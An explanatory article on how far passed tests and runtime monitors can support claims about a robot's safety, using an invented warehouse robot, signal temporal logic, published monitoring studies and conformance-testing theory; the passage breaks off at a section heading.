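# How much confidence testing can give in a robot's safety, and how many tests are enough

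## Robots, safety monitors, simulations and tests

A safety monitor is a program that checks a robot's behaviour against a written rule, either while the robot runs or afterwards from a recording. Engineers call the precise form of the rule the specification. Before letting a robot work near people, developers run it many times under a monitor, partly in simulation and partly in physical tests, and count the passes. Judging how strongly those passes support a claim of safety requires both logic and statistics.

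Many such rules come from standards such as ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that share a workspace with people. A developer has to argue in advance that the robot will keep to the limits on speed and distance. In *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) point out that these assessments are only estimates, so they add monitors that check the limits in practice.

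### The warehouse robot and its rule

One example is a wheeled robot that carries bins from warehouse shelves to a packing station, in aisles where people also walk. Its specification requires only that its speed be at most 0.25 m/s whenever a person is within 1.5 m. That limit is less than a sixth of 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used in ISO/TS 15066 calculations when a person's speed is not measured.

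The robot is invented, but industry uses similar rules. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common arrangement in which the robot moves at full speed while the person is far away, slows down when they come nearer, and stops when they are close. Real rules often calculate the distance instead of fixing it. In *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues wrote a monitor for a simulated robot that assembles kits of parts. Their minimum distance, in metres, was 2.5 times the person's speed, plus 1.0 times the robot's speed, plus 2.6. A person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 0.25 m/s would need 6.85 m. For a robot arm that stops within a tenth of a second, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 m, before any allowance for errors in locating the person. The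 example here uses a fixed 1.5 m to avoid this calculation.

As a formula, the warehouse rule is

□ ( d ≤ 1.5 → v ≤ 0.25 )

Here d is the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person, and v is the robot's speed in metres per second. The arrow means "implies", so the part in brackets is false only when d is at most 1.5 and v is above 0.25. The square means "always", so the part in brackets has to be true at every moment (some tools write G, for "globally"). The notation is signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced to state desired properties of quantities that vary continuously. Older temporal logics worked with statements that are either true or false, such as "the door is open". Signal temporal logic adds numerical thresholds, and time limits where a rule needs them.

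### One run, from sensors to verdict

A run is one execution of the robot from a start condition to an end condition, and each test is one run. For example, a run might begin when the robot leaves the shelves with a bin and end when it reaches the packing station. A laser scanner measures the distance to nearby objects, software identifies which of them are people, and wheel sensors measure speed. These readings, repeated many times a second, form two recorded signals, the distance d and the speed v. The simulator used by Ferrando and colleagues held the positions and speeds but did not send them out, so they added a small program that published them 100 times a second for the monitor to read.

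Suppose a person walks towards the warehouse robot at 1 m/s while the robot drives towards the person at 1 m/s. After one second the robot starts to brake, losing 0.2 m/s every tenth of a second. Five of the samples look like this:

| Time (s) | Distance d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | Person within 1.5 m? | Rule at this moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | no | holds |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | no | holds |
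| 1.2 | 1.64 | 0.60 | no | holds |
| 1.3 | 1.49 | 0.40 | yes | broken |
| 1.4 | 1.36 | 0.20 | yes | holds |

The verdict is "fail" because one bad row is enough, even though the robot touched nobody and was slow enough a tenth of a second later. If it had begun to brake a tenth of a second sooner, it would have slowed to 0.20 m/s while the person was still 1.56 m away, and the run would have passed.

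Some monitors also give a signed score that measures how close the run came to the opposite verdict. For these five samples, the score is −0.01 because the person was one centimetre inside the limit at 1.3 s. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that monitors and scores simulated robots in this way. It lists the signals a simulator can supply, connects them to the formulas a developer writes, and reports the scores as the robot moves.

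A robot can succeed at its task and still fail a safety monitor's checks. In one of Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tests, two robot control programs had to turn on a stove and put a pot on it. The first succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and the second in all 50. But 42 of the first program's successful runs and 47 of the second's exceeded a contact-force limit of 140 newtons, in each case while a robot finger pressed the stove button. Ferrando and colleagues likewise found that a robot in their competition could hit a simulated person and still get the top score.

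A run can count as a pass without testing the rule. If nobody comes near the robot, d never drops to 1.5 and the bracket is true throughout. In *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) used monitors that recorded such runs as "not checked", separately from satisfied and not satisfied. The formula also contains the word "always". Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) note in their survey, *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, that on a finite recording "always" can only mean that no violation occurred while the recording lasted.

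### Monitors that report and monitors that act

The warehouse run used an observing monitor, which reported the violation without acting on it, as a monitor should in a test. An intervening monitor also acts, for instance by stopping the robot or switching to a simpler controller.

The same monitoring software can often either record events or block unsafe actions. ROSMonitoring, a tool for robots built on the widely used Robot Operating System, has a logging mode that stores events for later analysis and a filtering mode that holds each message until the monitor has checked it. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, used the filtering mode on a simulated robot with an arm on a moving base. The monitor allowed the base to drive only when the arm was in a safe position, and it rejected new arm movements while the base was driving. The robot's navigation and arm software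 needed no changes.

It is harder for a monitor to act than to report, because it has to act before the rule is broken. The warehouse robot still satisfies its rule when it is moving at 1 m/s with a person 1.51 m away. But its brakes need almost 0.4 seconds to slow it to 0.25 m/s, and by then the person will be well inside the distance limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a constraint now from the smaller set in which the system can go on satisfying it, in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the first set but not the second, because it hasn't hit the wall but can't stop in time.

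Their main example is an automatic system on an F-16. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the plane went into a dive. The system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. As is typical of such systems, a monitor watches the vehicle's state, and a backup controller replaces the main controller's commands when necessary. Other monitors intervene only by stopping the machine. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes one for robots that take their plans from a language model. It halts the robot on any violation and then rejects every later action, so the planner cannot override it.

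When developers test a robot with an intervening monitor switched on, they are testing the robot and the monitor together, so they learn little about how the robot would behave alone.

### What a simulator replaces

A simulator replaces the world around the robot's software. Araiza-Illan and colleagues tested a home-care robot's control code this way. A physics simulator modelled the flat and the robot's body, and other programs simulated the person, the sensors and a small dog. One of the rules was a speed limit of 0.25 m/s, which the robot broke in 38 of 150 runs because nothing in the motion control of its base enforced it.

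For the warehouse robot, a physics program would calculate how quickly the loaded machine brakes, a model of the scanner would produce the distance readings, and a script would move the person along the aisle. Instead of using the simulated scanner, the monitor can read exact positions directly from the simulator, as Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tool does. A monitor on a physical robot can't do this because it relies on real sensors, which report late, at different times, and sometimes wrongly.

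Simulated tests can run faster than real ones. Mensah and Kress-Gazit measured about 27 milliseconds of computing per control step on a single desktop machine, including monitoring, in tests where each step represents 50 milliseconds of robot time. The simulated robot therefore ran nearly twice as fast as a real one, and a developer with more computers can run more copies in parallel. Each extra run uses some electricity but needs no floor space or staff and breaks no hardware. Simulated runs are also repeatable. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit reran 47 recorded runs, each reproduced the original states exactly up to the moment of first success, which would be impossible with a real robot and a real person. Simulation can also start before the hardware exists.

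The main advantage of simulation is that collisions injure nobody. The most informative tests of the warehouse rule are those in which someone steps out from behind a shelf at the last moment, and no developer will ask a colleague to do that a thousand times in front of an unproven machine. However, the robot may fail more or less often in reality than in simulation, a difference known as the simulator gap.

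### Failure probability, operating mix and confidence

A failure is a run in which the robot violates the specification, like the run in the table. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a run drawn at random from real use is a failure. If p is 1 in 10,000 and the robot makes 200 trips a day, the warehouse will have a failure about every 50 days on average.

The phrase "drawn at random from real use" matters because p depends on where the robot works as well as on the robot itself. Suppose that in 70% of trips the aisle is empty and the robot never fails. In 25% a person is in plain view, and the robot fails once in 100,000 such trips. In the remaining 5% someone steps out from behind a shelf, and it fails once in 1,000. Weighting each rate by its share gives a p of about 1 in 19,000. If the same robot, with the same software, is moved to a busier warehouse where people step out in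 20% of trips and the aisle is empty in only 55%, p rises to about 1 in 4,900. The shares of trips in which each kind of situation occurs in real use make up the operating mix, known in the literature as the operational profile.

A developer can't observe p directly, so they run tests, compare the result with a limit, such as 1 failure in 1,000 runs, and accept or reject the robot. The confidence level is how often this procedure rejects a robot whose p is above the limit. At 95% confidence, at most 5 in 100 such robots would be accepted by chance.

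The 95% confidence level describes how reliably the procedure rejects robots that exceed the limit. It is not the probability that an accepted robot is within the limit, which also depends on what one had reason to believe before the tests. If a factory builds only robots that exceed the limit, the procedure will reject at least 95 in 100 of them, but every robot it accepts will still exceed the limit.

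### Three claims about safety

People who report test results tend to treat three different claims as interchangeable: that no failure was seen, that failures are rarer than some rate at a stated confidence, and that failure is impossible.

The statement "no failure was seen" covers only the tests already run and can be checked against their log, so it can be true of a robot that can still fail. Araiza-Illan and colleagues also tested a robot that hands table legs to a person, under the rule that it must not let go of a leg unless its sensors show the person is ready. They ran 160 tests generated more or less at random and 160 derived from a formal model of the task, and saw no violation of this rule. A further 160 tests, generated by software agents that imitate human goals and plans, produced two violations. After the first 320 tests, it would have been true to report that no failure was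 seen, although the rule had come into play in only 121 of them.

"Fewer than 1 run in 1,000 fails, at 95% confidence" is also a statement about future runs. Supporting it requires a count of runs, a reason to think those runs resemble the operating mix, and a calculation that connects the two. Even if the statement is true, failures may happen. Civil aviation also uses a limit that is extremely small but not zero. Hobbs and colleagues cite the definition of an "extremely improbable" event as one with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

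The claim that a robot cannot fail covers every run it could ever make, including those in situations nobody has thought of. Engineers can sometimes prove such a claim about a mathematical model. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe model checking, which explores every possible execution of a model and either confirms the specification or returns a run that breaks it. They contrast it with falsification, which searches for a single run that breaks the specification. Falsification finds bugs but gives a weaker guarantee. A real robot, however, can behave differently from its model. Bartocci and colleagues call complete formal verification of machines that act in the physical world "impossible, if not meaningless", because no practically exact model of that world exists. Hobbs and colleagues are more hopeful about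 proofs, but they also warn that a guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs too much from its model.

Suppose the warehouse rule is correct, meaning that every unsafe event violates it and no safe event does, and that the robot has passed every simulated and physical test. What limit on p do those passes support, at what confidence, and under what assumptions about the operating mix and the simulator? Could any number of passes show that failure is impossible? If not, how many are enough to let the robot drive among people?

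## What a correct monitor specification settles and what it leaves open

A specification is correct when every unsafe event violates it and every violation is unsafe. The warehouse rule isn't correct if dropping a bin on someone's foot counts as unsafe, because the robot can do that at 0.2 m/s without breaking the rule. Nor is it correct if the robot breaks the rule by driving at 0.3 m/s past a person who is 1.4 m away but safe behind a strong fence. The discussion below assumes that the developers have dealt with all such cases, so the rule is correct.

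If the monitor's specification is correct, its verdict settles whether an observed run was safe. The run in the earlier table was unsafe because it broke the rule, even though the robot touched nobody. The same is true of the robot that pressed a stove button too hard, even if no harm came of it. Citing the lack of harm in either case is an objection to the rule, which is assumed to be correct.

### What rule checks find that crash tests miss

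Checking precise rules also reveals faults that other tests miss. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) counts such faults in nine robotic systems, including an unmanned ground vehicle and a warehouse assistant. The team took recordings of the messages that pass between a robot's programs, changed some of the values, and replayed the recordings to see how the software responded. Testers who do this usually look only for crashes, but Zizyte's team also checked invariants, which are properties that must hold at all times, such as a speed limit or a minimum message rate.

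The ground vehicle was the only system that came with a concrete safety specification. It had 27 distinct bugs, and 22 of them were found only by the invariant checks. For the four open-source systems, the testers had to derive their own rules from the documentation, and only 9 of the 34 bugs were found solely by those checks. All nine systems violated at least one invariant. One robot's arm could strike its own body. The developers were told about this bug but didn't fix it, and the robot later wrecked the tool at the end of its arm in such a collision.

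These figures compare invariant checks with crash checks. Zizyte and colleagues also argue that passing unit tests isn't enough, but they give no figures for this. A unit test runs one piece of software by itself and compares its output with the right answer. Their argument is a good one, because a test of the warehouse robot's braking function can't show how fast the whole robot is going when somebody steps out from behind a shelf.

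### What a fail proves and what a pass proves

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) counts a system as satisfying a safety property only if every possible trace of it does, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. A single fail verdict, if correct, therefore refutes the claim that a robot is always safe, and later passes can't restore that claim. If the developers fix the fault, any new claim is about a changed robot. A single pass rules out a violation in one run, but other possible runs could still violate the property. The next section explains why more passes don't settle whether the robot is always safe.

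Even for its own run, a pass holds only up to the moment the recording stops. The warehouse run would have passed if its recording had stopped at 1.2 seconds, a tenth of a second before the violation. A longer recording can turn a pass into a fail, but it can't reverse a fail. *Requirements-based Monitors for Real-Time Systems* (Peters and Parnas, 2002) gives the example of a robot arm that traces a path through a maze with a pen. Once the pen has touched a wall, the run is unacceptable, however long the arm goes on without touching another. Before the monitor can be useful again, someone has to put the robot back into a known state and restart the monitor, which amounts to starting a new run.

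By contrast, a recording can show that a robot has followed the rule "the robot eventually delivers the bin", but not that it has broken the rule, because the robot might still deliver the bin after the recording ends. Peters and Parnas recommend replacing rules like this with time limits, which a monitor can check. The warehouse rule doesn't need this change because it only forbids something.

### Errors in the monitor's code and sensors

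We have assumed so far that the monitor's verdicts are right, but a correct specification doesn't guarantee that. The programmer who turns the formula into code can make a mistake, and the sensors that supply d and v can give wrong values.

A small coding error can make a monitor produce wrong verdicts. Zizyte and colleagues found that several robots broke their speed limits when they received a speed command that was negative or not a number, and they suspect that naive speed checks were the cause. Those checks were in the robots' own code, but the programmer of a monitor could make the same mistake. Suppose the warehouse robot backs towards a person at 1 m/s and its wheel sensors report −1.0. The robot is violating the 0.25 m/s speed limit, but code that only tests whether −1.0 is at most 0.25 will pass it.

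The same team found that the drone software ArduPilot could let a drone exceed its speed limit in normal operation while its speed in each direction stayed below the limit. A warehouse robot that can move sideways would have the same problem. If it moves forwards at 0.2 m/s and sideways at 0.2 m/s, its overall speed is 0.28 m/s.

Sensors cause trouble in two ways, the simpler being that a monitor may share the robot's sensors. If the scanner doesn't pick up a person, the robot keeps driving at full speed, the monitor also detects no one within 1.5 m, and the run passes. Peters and Parnas point out that a monitor that reads only the software's inputs and outputs can check only whether the software behaves acceptably. To check the robot's behaviour in the world, a monitor needs its own sensors. For the maze robot, they suggest putting the maze on a digitizing tablet that detects the pen.

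The other problem is that every measurement has some error. Suppose the tablet can locate the pen to within 2 mm. A pessimistic monitor, in Peters and Parnas's terms, passes a run only if every pen position that fits the readings is acceptable, so it adds 2 mm to the required distance from the walls. An optimistic monitor passes a run if at least one position that fits the readings is acceptable, so it subtracts 2 mm.

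The difference matters for the warehouse run, which failed by one centimetre. Suppose the scanner is accurate to within 3 cm and the table contains all the samples. When the scanner measured 1.49 m, the person was between 1.46 m and 1.52 m away. A pessimistic monitor would fail this run and an optimistic one would pass it, and nobody could tell from the readings which verdict was right. If the 3 cm figure is accurate, a pass from a pessimistic monitor proves that the robot followed the rule at the sampled moments, and a fail from an optimistic monitor proves that it broke the rule.

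Peters and Parnas consider optimistic monitors unsuitable for safety-critical systems because they can pass unacceptable behaviour. But a pessimistic monitor fails some good runs, and in the worst case it fails all of them. For example, if the required distance plus the measurement error is more than half the width of the maze's corridors, no position of the pen can pass.

### Violations between two checks

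A monitor checks the rule at separate moments, and a violation can begin and end between them. Suppose the person in the earlier warehouse run had started 4.4 cm further from the robot, with everything else the same, and that the monitor checks the rule every 100 milliseconds. Around the critical moment, the run looks like this:

| Time (s) | Distance d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | Rule at this moment | Does the monitor check? |
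|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.300 | 1.53 | 0.40 | holds | yes |
| 1.325 | 1.50 | 0.35 | broken | no |
| 1.350 | 1.47 | 0.30 | broken | no |
| 1.375 | 1.43 | 0.25 | holds | no |
| 1.400 | 1.40 | 0.20 | holds | yes |

The person comes within 1.5 m at about 1.325 seconds, and the robot slows to the permitted speed at 1.375 seconds, so the violation lasts 50 milliseconds. At the last check before the violation, the person is still too far away for the limit to apply. By the next check the robot is slow enough, so the verdict is a pass.

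If the timing of the checks is independent of the timing of the violation, the chance that a check falls inside it is 50%, so this monitor would miss about half of all such violations. A developer who used it to count failures would count about half the true number. To catch every violation that lasts 50 milliseconds, the checks have to be at most 50 milliseconds apart. The program that Ferrando and colleagues added to their simulator sent out positions and speeds every 10 milliseconds, so their monitor would have had about five chances to catch such a violation. Frequent checks help only if the sensors deliver new readings just as often.

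A pessimistic monitor could also account for what might happen between checks. At 1.3 seconds the person is 3.4 cm outside the limit, and the gap is closing at 1.4 m/s, so the person will cross the limit in about 24 milliseconds. The robot needs 75 milliseconds to slow to 0.25 m/s, so a monitor that made this calculation would correctly fail the run.

### How simple rules misfire on recordings

Assuming a correct specification means assuming both that the formula is right and that every term in it matches the right events. Getting the terms to match is harder than it looks. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of monitors for simulated robots that do kitchen and tabletop tasks. The team started from ten short rule templates and found that most of them, taken literally, would give wrong verdicts on recorded runs, sometimes failing good behaviour and sometimes passing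 bad behaviour.

One template requires that once a robot has grasped an object, the grasp stays stable until release. If the recording ends while the robot is still holding the object properly, the run fails because no release was recorded. If the object slips out of a closing gripper and lands somewhere, the run passes because the signals look like a release. The simulator's contact readings also flicker, so a grasp can seem to end for a single 50-millisecond sample while the object is still in the gripper.

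Huang and colleagues replaced this template with two rules. One requires the object to move with the gripper throughout the grasp, though a recording can end mid-grasp without causing a failure. The other checks the end of every grasp for evidence that the robot meant to let go, such as an opening gripper or an object that already rests on something, with an exception for when the robot grasps the object again before the two have separated. To deal with flicker, the monitor ignores any change in what the robot is holding until the change has lasted five samples. Huang and colleagues also set a five-second limit for rules that require something to happen eventually, such as an object coming to rest after its release.

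The slipping object exposed a fault in the rule, which counted a drop as a release. A correct specification has no such faults. The flicker was a fault in the readings, and it would cause errors in a monitor's output even if the rule were correct.

A repair for faulty readings can easily change the rule that a monitor checks. The SafeManip monitors report a forbidden contact only when it lasts for more than 20 samples, or one second. This threshold was set at the 90th percentile of the measured contact durations, so about nine in ten of those contacts would go unreported. That may be reasonable when a plate brushes against a cupboard, but an accident between a robot arm and a person can be over in a second. Where brief contact is unsafe, a monitor with this tolerance no longer checks the correct specification.

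To test the monitors, a human reviewer checked recordings of people operating the robots by remote control. The reviewer examined all 81 violations that the monitors had reported, along with 19 passes, and agreed with every result. This is good evidence that the monitors raise few false alarms on such recordings, but much weaker evidence that they miss few violations, because 19 passes are a small sample. The monitors also had access to the simulator's exact positions and contacts.

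### Runs in which the rule never applies

A correct pass may still be an empty one, meaning that the rule never came into play, as when the warehouse robot meets nobody.

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) shows how common empty passes can be. The team studied a robot with a humanoid upper body that picks up an object and holds it out to a person. The robot lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling on it. The team wrote rules for the handover, several of them inspired by industrial safety standards, and checked them in 500 simulated runs and 100 physical ones.

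Ten volunteers each did ten runs of the physical tests. Eight had experience in robotics. All of them practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, and they were told to make every handover succeed. They succeeded in 88 of the 100 runs.

An early version of the simulator had given 80 successes in 100, mainly because the simulated gripper dropped the object far too often. Webster's team adjusted the simulator until its faults occurred about as often as the real ones, and then carried out the 500 runs, of which 439 succeeded. That is 87.8%, almost the same as the physical result, but the match is partly a product of the adjustment. For the other rules, the results differed more:

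| Rule | Simulated runs in which it applied | Simulated failures | Physical runs in which it applied | Physical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the handover | 500 | 61 | 100 | 12 |
| Don't hand over if the person isn't ready | 53 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Hand over if the person is ready | 446 | 0 | 98 | 10 |
| Decide within a time limit | 500 | 1 | 93 | 0 |
| Always time out, release or decide not to release | 500 | 1 | 93 | 0 |
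| Don't close the hand when the person is too close | 500 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Start at restricted speed | 500 | 63 | 98 | 20 |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s within 10 cm of the person | 0 | – | 90 | 0 |

The last rule is almost the warehouse rule with a shorter distance. It never applied in 500 simulated runs, because the simulated person and the robot never came within 10 cm of each other. Reporting "no violations of the speed limit in 500 runs" would have been true but would have given no evidence about the robot's speed near people. Real volunteers came that close in at least 90 of the 100 physical runs, and the robot kept to the limit each time. However, the monitor took its speeds and distances from the robot's own sensors, and Webster and colleagues advise using independent sensors in real safety assessments.

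The rule against handing over to a person who isn't ready never applied in the physical tests, because every volunteer was ready every time. The simulated person was also ready in all 600 runs, but the rule appeared to apply in 53 of them because the monitor's code relied on sensor reports to decide whether the person was ready. The sensors missed the person's pull in 32 runs and the position of the person's hand in 21.

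The same shortcut in the code hid failures of the opposite rule, that the robot must hand over the object when the person is ready. The robot passed all 446 checks in simulation, but in the physical tests, where people judged readiness by watching, it failed 10 times in 98 because its sensors hadn't registered a person who was ready.

An earlier version of the simulation monitor had a similar gap. It started checking a handover only once the sensors reported that the person was ready, so if the robot dropped the object before then, the check never started. The team noticed the drops by watching the simulation and changed the monitor to start checking when the robot grasped the object.

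The simulation was more informative about rules that applied in every simulated run. The robot broke the rule about starting at restricted speed in 63 of 500 simulated runs (about 13%) and 20 of 98 physical ones (about 20%). It failed to decide in time in one simulated run and no physical ones. That failure came from a crash in the robot's control code, which couldn't connect to its motion planner. Webster's team thought the crash might never happen on the real robot, but that more physical testing couldn't completely rule it out.

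Whether an empty pass counts as evidence depends on the claim. In the operating mix described earlier, the aisle is empty in 70% of trips, so about 700 of 1,000 test trips drawn from that mix will be empty passes. They count toward a claim about the failure probability p, because the aisle is empty just as often in real use. For a claim about how the robot behaves around people, at most about 300 of the passes count, and only about 50 of those involve someone stepping out from behind a shelf.

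For claims about behaviour in particular situations, Huang and colleagues divide the number of times a rule was violated by the number of times it applied. In one of their two simulators, collisions and bad contacts were the most frequent violations, but the rule about them applied between 8 and 19 times per run, while the rule that a released object must settle applied about twice. The two rules were similarly likely to be broken each time they applied. Huang and colleagues also recorded how many of a task's rules applied in each run, because a robot that gets stuck early does very little and so breaks few rules.

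## Why no finite set of tests proves safety

Suppose the warehouse robot has passed 10,000 test runs and its monitor was right every time. The robot may well always obey its rule, but the passes don't prove it, because a different control program could have produced the same 10,000 recordings and still break the rule in some other run.

### Two programs with the same test results

Such a program is easy to describe. Suppose the original program never breaks the rule. The tests include only a finite number of approach speeds, so there are gaps between them. Suppose nobody approached the robot at a speed between 1.4142 and 1.4143 m/s, and a copy of the program has one extra instruction not to brake if a person approaches at a speed in this gap. The extra instruction does nothing in any of the 10,000 tests, so the copy sends the wheels the same commands as the original and passes the same tests.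 But the first time somebody approaches at 1.41425 m/s, the robot drives at full speed to within 1.5 m of them.

Passing 10,000 tests doesn't prove that a program always obeys the rule, because the flawed copy passes the same tests and sometimes breaks it. Adding a test at 1.41425 m/s would expose this copy, but any finite set of tests leaves gaps, and another copy could break the rule in one of them.

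Some faults appear only when a run lasts longer than any test did. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) make this argument in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* for machines that return an output for each input in a series. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine can respond correctly to the first N and go wrong after that. Ordinary bugs can behave this way. Suppose the warehouse robot counts its sensor readings, 100 a second, in 16 bits of memory, which can't hold a number above 65,535. The count overflows after about 11 minutes. If no test run lasted longer than ten minutes, the developers have never seen what the robot does after the overflow, which could first happen when a blocked aisle makes a trip last twelve minutes.

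We have good reason to think the flawed copy is unlikely, because no developer would write an instruction to ignore people who walk at 1.41425 m/s. But that reason comes from knowing how people write programs, not from the test results. Narrow faults can also occur without a malicious programmer, as they did in the robots that broke their speed limits when given negative commands.

The objection is even weaker for robots controlled by a trained neural network. A reviewer who read the flawed copy would notice the extra instruction, but a neural network is a large collection of numbers with no such line to find. Manganaris and colleagues describe learned control programs as hard to interpret, unreliable in conditions unlike their training, and vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to cause a mistake. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled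 Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that a perfect machine-learning model exists for any real-world application, because testers find failures in these models so easily.

### Dijkstra's remark and the problem of induction

The best-known version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". In the notes, the remark is a corollary to a discussion of a piece of hardware, though people usually quote it on its own.

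The hardware was a circuit in a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, or about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but Dijkstra argued that users still need every one to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will ask for. The warehouse robot likewise will meet only a few of the situations it could meet, and the developers can't say which.

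Dijkstra's "never" applies to mechanisms that the tester treats as a black box, looking only at what goes in and what comes out. He concluded that the tester has to look inside. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he explained that a tester who studies a mechanism's structure can show that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. He thought this reasoning might eventually reduce the number of tests necessary for software to zero.

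Philosophers call the more general difficulty the problem of induction. In the eighteenth century David Hume pointed out that no number of observed cases logically guarantees the next one. The past success of such predictions doesn't guarantee it either, because that success is itself a set of observed cases. Even if engineers assume that gravity and friction will be the same tomorrow as they are today, they can't infer from passed tests that the robot is always safe, because a program can treat one case differently from its neighbours for no physical reason. It could, for example, make an exception for people who walk at 1.41425 m/s.

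### The untested situations in one warehouse aisle

The flawed copy's gap was between two walking speeds, but gaps can occur in many other conditions. The person can step out at any point along the aisle and at any moment of the trip. If the software that identifies people uses a camera as well as the scanner, the light also matters, and it changes continuously as the sun moves across a skylight. Between any two positions, moments or light levels that the developers have tested, there is always another that they haven't, so infinitely many situations remain untested however many tests they run.

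One might reply that digital sensors round everything they measure, so the robot can only distinguish a finite number of situations. That is true, but the number is far too large to be useful. Suppose the developers describe a situation by only four quantities and round each of them:

| Quantity | Range | Step | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the person steps out | 10 m of aisle | 1 mm | 10,000 |
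| When they step out | 30 seconds | 1 millisecond | 30,000 |
| How fast they walk | up to 2 m/s | 1 mm/s | 2,000 |
| Brightness | up to 1,000 lux | 1 lux | 1,000 |

These values combine into 6 × 10^14 situations. A simulator running one situation per second would need about 19 million years to try them all. The table also leaves out the person's clothing, the weight of the bin, the state of the floor and anyone else in the aisle.

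Even then, passing one test per situation would prove the rule only if the robot always did the same thing in the same situation. Many robots don't, because their programs run in parallel with varying timing or because the control program makes random choices.

### Small systems in which every case can be tried

A finite set of tests can prove a property if developers know enough about how the system works. In the simplest case, the system has so few possible inputs that they can try them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter commentary on Dijkstra's remark, adds that even when the inputs are infinite, testers can prove that a program works for a limited range. Its example is a function that handles any date within 10,000 years of today. A computer can check all of these roughly 7.3 million dates.

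Some parts of a robot can be simple enough to test with every possible input. Suppose a small circuit decides whether to apply the warehouse robot's brakes from three yes-or-no signals: whether a person is within 1.5 m, whether the speed is above 0.25 m/s, and whether someone has pressed the stop button. There are eight combinations, so eight tests are enough to establish whether the circuit gives the right output, provided that the output depends only on those signals. A circuit with a hidden timer could pass all eight and fail an hour later. The tests can't rule out a timer, so the developers have to check the circuit diagram. The tests also don't show whether the scanner that supplies the first signal works correctly.

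### State machines with a known number of states

Many components do have memory. A simple model of such a component is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each input produces an output and may move the machine to another state. The warehouse robot's mode logic could be such a machine, with five states (idle, driving, slowing, stopped and unloading) and four inputs (start, stop, person near and person gone). In conformance testing, engineers compare a real component with a reference machine that gives the right output for every series of inputs.

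A series of inputs can be of any length, so there are infinitely many of them. Yet in the 1970s Chow and Vasilevskii independently found a finite set of tests, now known as the W-method, that covers them all if the component being tested has no more states than the reference machine. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), a component that meets this condition and passes the tests must give the same outputs as the reference machine on every series of inputs.

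Each test has three parts: inputs that bring the component to a chosen state, inputs that try out what it does from there, and inputs whose outputs reveal which state it has ended up in. When the component can't have more states than the reference machine, the middle part needs only one input. But if it may have extra states, the tester has to try every longer series that might lead to them. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a combination lock, which the computer scientist Edward Moore used in early work on the subject. The lock opens only after one particular series of digits, so someone who doesn't know the code has to try every possible series. Similarly, a faulty state can be reachable only through one particular series of inputs.

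The number of tests therefore grows very quickly. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), it grows in proportion to the square of the number of reference states, multiplied by the number of inputs raised to the power of one more than the number of extra states. With five reference states and four inputs, that is 5² × 4^(e+1), where e is the number of extra states. Vaandrager and Melse add that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. For the mode logic, the rough scale is as follows:

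| Overlooked yes-or-no variables | Possible states | Extra states | Tests, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 107 billion |
| 3 | 40 | 35 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

The 100 tests no longer prove anything if the developers have overlooked a single variable. If the developers allow for two overlooked variables, they can't run all the tests they would then need. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes that an upper limit on the number of states is hard to estimate in practice. Vaandrager and Melse go further and write that there is typically no sensible way to justify a small limit for a black box.

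Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption, about how hard the extra states are to reach instead of how many there are. Suppose the tester has one series of inputs for reaching each of the five reference states, and assumes that every other state of the component is at most two inputs away from the end of one of these series. Such a component could have up to 85 states. Vaandrager and Melse prove that two well-known ways of choosing tests, both related to the W-method, catch every fault in such components. Engineers had designed these tests for components with at most seven states, so the tests work for much larger components than their designers claimed. Three other popular methods don't always catch every fault in these larger components.

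This is progress, but the tester still has to know something about the component's internals. The sensor count that overflows after 11 minutes would violate both the old and new assumptions, because it takes 65,536 readings to reach the faulty state. These methods also apply only to components that work in discrete steps and always respond to the same inputs in the same way. Testers could use them to verify the warehouse robot's mode logic, but not its braking distance.

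### Safety margins that change slowly

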